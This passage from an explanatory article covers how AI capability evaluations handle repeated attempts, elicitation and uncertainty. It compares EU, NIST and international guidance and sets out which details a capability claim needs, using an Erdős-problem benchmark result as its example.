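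According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The total shows how quickly the list is shrinking, but it doesn't change Astra's score or give a success rate for any other system.

### Official guidance and current practice

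Official guidance on testing covers repeated attempts but mostly leaves the number to the evaluator. The EU's voluntary code offers developers of the most advanced models a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories commit to evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which they can show through, for example, large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. Evaluation teams must also have enough computing power to rerun tests.

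The code is more definite about elicitation. Developers must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant misusers could, using tools and software that match the expected use. Since misusers can retry, this seems to require a realistic number of attempts, although the code doesn't specify how many. Developers may also treat a model as similarly safe to an older one based partly on benchmark scores, and they must allow a safety margin for measurement error. The public may never see these details, since developers have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

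Some developers report repeated attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the code, mentions pass@5 results in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and flexible token limits in tests of hacking. Five attempts are better than one but may still be too few. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, pass@5 is 23%, while an attacker with sixty attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

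NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments in early 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary US guidance. In their comment, the Princeton researchers criticise the draft for treating the number of attempts per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They argue that repetition should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't distinguish models like the imaginary A and B. NIST's approach makes sense when the goal is an average score, since adding new questions usually helps more than repeating old ones. The Princeton researchers have the better argument for someone who has to rely on an agent.

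The most detailed advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan. The paper recommends attempting each question several times and recording the number of attempts. Pass@k, a majority vote and an average measure different things, so it advises evaluators to choose the one that fits their purpose and say which they used. For risk assessment, it suggests using worst-case figures instead of averages.

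It also warns against improving prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that leaves only 20 to 30 for the final test. With 25 questions, one attempt at each and a score near 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points. The network accepts that this split is only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

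The table compares this guidance with what evaluators and a developer have done in practice.

| Source | Number of attempts | Elicitation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, code of practice | No fixed number; repeated runs are one example of rigour | At least what misusers could achieve | Significance and power are examples of rigour |
| NIST, draft AI 800-2 | Evaluator weighs cost against uncertainty | Depends on the purpose of the test | Separates luck on each attempt from the choice of questions |
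| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Several per question, with the number on record | Tune on separate questions; record discarded settings | Standard errors or intervals |
| AISI, first simulated network attack | 10 per model version | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Success counts |
| Epoch AI, Erdős problems | 1 per problem in the scored run | One published agent for all models | Bars of one standard error |
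| OpenAI, ten proofs | Not disclosed | Amount of human guidance not disclosed | No success rate to attach an interval to |

The number of attempts needed depends on the success rate that would matter, so a universal minimum would make little sense. Guidance could instead require evaluators to name that rate in advance and make enough attempts to detect it. If a rate of 5% would be a concern, they would need about sixty attempts.

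### The items a claim needs

Readers can judge a capability claim, and apply it to their own use, if it includes:

- the task, and how the evaluators chose it
- the rule for success, and who or what applies it
- the exact model version and its settings, such as the prompt, the temperature and the reasoning effort
- the scaffold, including tools, memory and any human help
- the number of attempts, including the failures, and how the evaluators combined the results
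- the budget for each attempt in money, tokens or time
- the success rate, with an interval and the group of tasks it applies to

The opening summary of Adamczewski and Bloom's paper contains the sentence "One (GPT-6 Astra) scored 3%, and all others scored 0%." The rest of the paper supplies what is missing, but a reader who sees only this sentence can't tell whether Astra solved 3% of the problems or succeeded in 3% of many attempts at each. A complete version would be:

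> A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, which Thomas Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. An attempt succeeded if a proof checker accepted a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. The model worked without human help or internet access, in the default configuration of Epoch AI's published agent, which provides Lean, algebra software and an offline library of mathematics papers. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. The model succeeded in 2 of 68 attempts, or 2.9% (95% interval: 0.4% to 10.2%).

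The interval is calculated as if the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, but Bloom picked them by his own judgement. A careful report would include this caveat and the error in the price. A headline has no room for these details, but "solved 2 of 68 open problems with one $300 attempt at each" fits and gives the number of problems, the number of attempts and the budget.
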